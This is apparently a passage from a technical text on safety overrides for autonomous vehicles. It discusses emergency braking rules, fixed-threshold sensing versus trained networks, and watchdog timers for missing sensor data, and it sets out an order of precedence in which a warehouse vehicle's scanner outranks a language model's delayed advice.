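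### Emergency braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking is the most widespread example of a sensor override. The main international rule is UN Regulation 152. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's consultation draft, *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), reprints the regulation and proposes to adopt it. On a dry road in good light, a passenger car approaching a crossing pedestrian at up to 40 km/h must not hit the pedestrian. If the car approaches at 60 km/h, any impact must be at 35 km/h or less. The same limits apply to hitting another car from behind.

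These limits imply a response time, although the regulation doesn't set one. A car that brakes at 9 m/s² needs 6.9 m to stop from 40 km/h, so it has to start braking about 0.6 seconds before it would reach the pedestrian. When the obstacle is another car, the system must also warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before it brakes, if it can anticipate the collision that early. To give that warning, it needs to detect the danger about 1.4 seconds before the expected collision.

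The US rule is harder to meet. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires the car to avoid contact in every test, including tests with pedestrians in the dark. Each pedestrian test starts 4 seconds before the collision would occur. If a model takes 5 seconds to respond, its advice based on an image from the start of the test would arrive a second after the collision.

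In one test, a child-sized dummy walks out from behind two parked cars while the test car approaches at up to 50 km/h. The parked cars can be as little as 2.2 m from the middle of the test car's path, and the dummy covers that distance at 5 km/h in about 1.6 seconds. At 50 km/h, the test car travels 22 m in that time. Braking at 9 m/s² takes almost 11 m of that, which leaves about 0.8 seconds to detect the dummy and apply the brakes.

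The US rule dates from 2024, and its deadline for most manufacturers is still 1 September 2029. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, described how litigation and a regulatory freeze had left carmakers unsure whether and in what form the rule would take effect. On 24 November 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed postponing the deadline to 2031. The proposal is open for public comment, although the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final. A safety group quoted by Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

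NHTSA justifies the delay with preliminary tests of 2025 model-year cars, which had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, told Carrier Management (2024) that pedestrian braking systems had performed poorly in the dark in the institute's research. A 2022 IIHS study by Jessica Cicchino linked these systems with about a quarter fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but found no clear benefit on unlit roads at night.

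Most new cars in the US already have some form of emergency braking. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), 20 manufacturers have kept a voluntary promise to fit it to at least 95% of their light vehicles. The promise required much less than the US rule does. A system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in either of two tests, one at 12 mph and the other at 25 mph. We therefore can't assume that an override will prevent a particular collision just because a car has one.

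### The case for fixed logic

The override condition requires a fast decision but doesn't determine how the vehicle should make it. One option is non-learned sensing, which converts measurements into stop commands using fixed thresholds and geometry, with no trained weights. The warehouse vehicle's scanner works this way. The vehicle brakes if any distance measured within its path is below the threshold.

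The computing time is easy to bound. If each scan contains 1,000 distances, the software makes 1,000 comparisons, whether the aisle is empty or full of people. Engineers can measure the longest time this takes and include it in r. A language model's computing time, by contrast, varies from answer to answer.

Fixed thresholds are also easier to test than trained networks. ISO defines a sensor's detection capability as its ability to detect a specified test piece in a specified zone. An engineer can place a dark cylinder the width of a leg at many positions in front of the warehouse vehicle and check that it stops every time. Since the software compares only distances, success with the cylinder is good evidence that the vehicle will stop for a real leg of the same width and darkness. With a trained network, the same test is weaker evidence that the vehicle will stop for a person in an unusual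 coat, because the network may respond to features that the cylinder doesn't have.

The scanner and the language model are also likely to fail for different reasons. A confusing sign can mislead the model but has no effect on a distance measurement. Suppose each misses a hazard once in 1,000 encounters. If the failures are independent, both miss it once in a million encounters. If one in ten of the scanner's failures coincides with a failure of the model, for example because dust covers both the scanner and the camera, both miss it once in 10,000. A shared mount, power supply or computer can therefore remove most of the benefit of using both.

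The scanner and the language model provide redundancy only for hazards that both can respond to in time. When a worker steps out 5 m ahead, the model's answer will arrive too late, so the scanner has no backup. A designer who wants redundancy at that distance needs a second fast sensor.

The Cruise collision in San Francisco shows how useful a simple signal can be. The car stopped because a wheel was slipping, even though its software never recognised the pedestrian.

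### False stops, glass and meaning

A threshold can't distinguish a person from a strip of plastic film hanging off a pallet. If the scanner runs at 20 scans a second and gives a false reading once in 10,000 scans, it causes about seven false stops an hour. Each stop lasts at least 5 seconds if the vehicle then has to wait for advice based on a new image.

Requiring two bad scans in a row would reduce false stops to about one every 1,400 hours if the errors were independent. It would also delay a genuine stop by one scan, which adds 0.18 m to the distance needed. But plastic film stays in place from one scan to the next, so the vehicle would still stop for it.

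False stops can also make a vehicle less safe, because they encourage people to disable the sensor. UN Regulation 152 mentions the risk that drivers will do this. The US rule includes two tests for false braking at 80 km/h, one in which the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks and one in which it passes between two parked cars. The system must not add braking of 0.25 g or more. Steel reflects radar strongly, so a system that brakes at a simple threshold of echo strength could fail the steel-plate test.

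Missed hazards are more serious. A laser beam can pass through a glass door or bounce off it at an angle, so the scanner may measure the distance to something behind the glass. A beam that sweeps a few centimetres above the floor passes over an outstretched hand and under the raised forks of a forklift. Extra sensors can cover some of these gaps. Ultrasound reflects well from glass, and a second scanner can cover a higher plane.

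Adding more distance sensors doesn't help with hazards that depend on meaning. The model's warning about the chemical spill 8 m ahead would arrive too late, so the override condition leaves the decision to the fast loop, which can't detect the spill. For hazards like this, the vehicle has to drive slowly enough for the model's warning to arrive in time.

### Learned perception in the stop path

Some engineers therefore want trained networks in the stop path as well. They can point out that a trained network can be fast, since the small driving model in *RT-VLA* took 34 milliseconds per image, less than the warehouse vehicle's control period. A trained network can also recognise a person behind glass, or recognise plastic film and let the vehicle continue.

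Road rules let manufacturers choose the sensors for emergency braking and don't prohibit trained networks. The eCFR text defines emergency braking by what the system must detect and do, and the tests check whether the car stops when it should. This freedom is probably necessary, since a car has to brake for a pedestrian in the dark but drive over a steel plate without braking.

Machine safety is more conservative. The camera-based safeguards that ISO lists use either a known reference pattern or stereo vision, which calculates distance from the difference between two camera views. Neither method needs a trained network. Functional-safety standards, which cover how reliable a safety function must be and how engineers show it, have begun to address AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, describes ways to use AI in safety functions, including under the supervision of conventional software,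 but sets no requirements. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation allows safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, but requires an independent body to assess them.

A reasonable compromise is to let a trained network add stops but never cancel one triggered by the scanner. The network could then stop the vehicle for a hand on the floor that the laser misses. If the network failed to recognise a person standing in the aisle, the scanner would still stop the vehicle. This follows the same principle as advice that may only tighten the limits.

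With this compromise, the vehicle will still stop for plastic film, and the network will add false stops. To avoid stopping for film, the designer would have to let the network override the scanner, which would then no longer protect a person the network mistook for film. Removing the film is usually better in a warehouse. The case for a trained network is much stronger on a motorway, where a false stop can cause a crash behind the vehicle.

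### Late and missing sensor data

So far, the scanner has always delivered its measurements on time. *Maxwait* (Paladino, Li and Lee, 2026) considers what a braking program should do when data arrive late or not at all. Its example is a car with a lidar, which measures distance with laser light and delivers data every 50 milliseconds, and a radar, which delivers data every 100 milliseconds. The program has to start braking within 50 milliseconds of detecting an obstacle.

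Comparing the two sensors helps rule out false alarms, but only if both measurements come from the same moment. The program therefore uses a setting called maxwait, the longest time it will wait for missing data before continuing without them. At 0, 100 and 200 milliseconds, data from both sensors are due, and the program waits up to 50 milliseconds for them. At 50 and 150 milliseconds, only lidar data are due, so maxwait is zero and the program acts as soon as they arrive.

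The longer wait causes a problem if the radar fails, because the program then waits the full 50 milliseconds, which is all the time allowed before braking. The brake command therefore misses its deadline, and the software runs a separate fault routine instead of the normal braking code. The designer has to make sure that this routine also brakes. Alternatively, the lidar could trigger the brakes alone when an obstacle is very close, and the program could wait for the radar only when there is time.

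A routine for late data isn't enough either, because in the basic design it runs only when a late message arrives, so it never runs if the sensor has stopped sending. Paladino and colleagues solve this by adding a timer that triggers the program every 50 milliseconds, whether or not any data have arrived. The program then checks which measurements are present and can respond to a missing one within a known time. The paper presents this as a program design and reports no braking trials.

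The same method suits the warehouse vehicle. A watchdog timer can check for a new scan every 0.05 seconds, with a tolerance of perhaps 0.01 seconds, and brake if none has arrived. The extra 0.01 seconds raises the braking threshold by about 4 cm, to 3.18 m. The timer must not depend on the scanner or the language model.

A sensor can also fail while still sending data. If the scanner freezes and repeats an old scan, the data arrive on time but are wrong. A counter in each message reveals the repeat. The fast loop can also check that the racks move closer by 0.1 m per scan when the vehicle drives at 2 m/s. If they don't, either the scanner or the speed measurement is wrong, and the vehicle should stop.

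For cars, the US rule requires the braking system to check itself continuously for faults, including a blocked sensor, but it requires only a warning light in response. That is reasonable when a driver can take over, but the warehouse vehicle has nobody on board, so it has to stop.

Waiting is sometimes the right response. Paladino and colleagues describe an aircraft door that a pilot can open remotely. Opening it while its emergency slide is armed would inflate the slide, so a camera must first confirm that a ramp is in place. The door waits for the camera's result however long it takes, because a closed door at the gate does no harm. The warehouse vehicle should brake if data is missing while it is moving, but once it has stopped in a safe place, it should wait as long as necessary before setting off again.

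A fast loop can use slow results without waiting for them. In one example, a loop that runs 100 times a second sends its sensor data to a slower program, which returns an estimate every 100 milliseconds. The loop uses the estimate if it has arrived, and a timer detects when one is missing. The language model can deliver its advice in the same way, at much longer intervals.

### One order of precedence

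The warehouse vehicle can combine these rules with the earlier remedies by running four checks in every control period.

| Order | Check | What it relies on | Response if the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensor stop | The latest scan, or the absence of one | Brake at the full rate |
| 2 | Recoverability check | The latest scan, the measured speed and the next movement | Switch to the fallback controller |
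| 3 | Expiry check | The capture time and the conditions attached to the approval | Brake gently to a stop |
| 4 | Advice | The language model's latest valid output | Obey any order to slow down or stop |

The vehicle may move only if all four checks allow it. The order of the checks matters because the first two must finish within 0.05 seconds and must never wait for the other two. The order also determines how hard the vehicle brakes. If an approval expires, the vehicle stops gently to give a forklift behind it more time to react, but if a worker is 3 m ahead, it brakes fully, even if the approval expires at the same moment.

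The first two checks overlap, but the sensor stop concerns the vehicle's present speed, while the recoverability check also covers what the vehicle is about to do. Suppose the vehicle is moving at 1 m/s, an object is 2 m ahead, and the model advises 2 m/s. At 1 m/s, the sensor stop triggers only when the object is 1.44 m away, so the vehicle can continue. The recoverability check limits it to 1.36 m/s, because the object could be a person who starts walking towards it. That limit falls as the vehicle gets closer.

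The UN regulation on emergency braking in cars lets the driver override the system by steering or pressing hard on the accelerator. A driver sees the road as it is now and may know that the car is about to turn away from the obstacle. The language model's advice is based on an image from 5 seconds ago, so it shouldn't have the same authority.

### Four cases

The vehicle can follow advice that is fresh and agrees with the scanner. For example, the model advises "keep going at 2 m/s" based on an image that is 5 seconds old, and the scanner shows 12 m of free floor. All four checks allow the vehicle to continue. The approval expires when the image is 8 seconds old. The fast loop repeats the checks 60 times in the remaining 3 seconds, because the advice never exempts the vehicle from a check.

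**Stale and permissive advice.** The same approval is in force when a worker steps out from behind a rack 3.1 m ahead and walks towards the vehicle. The approval hasn't expired, but it is stale because the aisle is no longer clear. The next scan triggers the sensor stop. The vehicle travels 1.2 m and the worker up to 1.76 m, so the vehicle stops with about 0.14 m to spare. It then needs a new approval because the old one is based on an image taken before the stop.

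If the worker had stepped out only 2 m ahead, the vehicle would still have been moving at about 0.9 m/s when it reached the worker. No order of precedence can prevent this, because the scanner couldn't detect the worker any earlier. The vehicle has to slow down before it reaches places where racks block the scanner's view.

**Stale and cautious advice.** The model advises "stop before the next junction, someone is carrying a ladder across", but by the time the advice arrives, the worker has left and the scanner shows free floor. The vehicle should still stop, because a free path in the scan can't rule out everything the model may have detected, such as a spill or a warning sign, and the fast loop can't reliably tell from the wording which of the model's reasons still apply. With one request at a time, an unnecessary stop usually lasts 5 to 10 seconds, until an answer based on a newer image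 lifts the order.

This applies only to orders to slow down or stop. A cautious-sounding order that requires movement, such as "Back away from the ladder", must still pass the first three checks, using a sensor that covers the area behind the vehicle, because somebody may now be standing there.

**Sensor fault.** If the scanner stops sending data while the model's approval is still valid and its last image showed an empty aisle, the timer detects the missing scan and the vehicle brakes at the full rate. It can't continue slowly on the model's advice, because someone could walk 8 m before the next warning took effect. If a second scanner covers the same area and is good enough by itself, the designer can let the vehicle drive on at a lower speed. Otherwise, it stays stopped and calls for a person. When the scans resume, the vehicle still needs an approval based on an image taken after the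 fault before it can set off.
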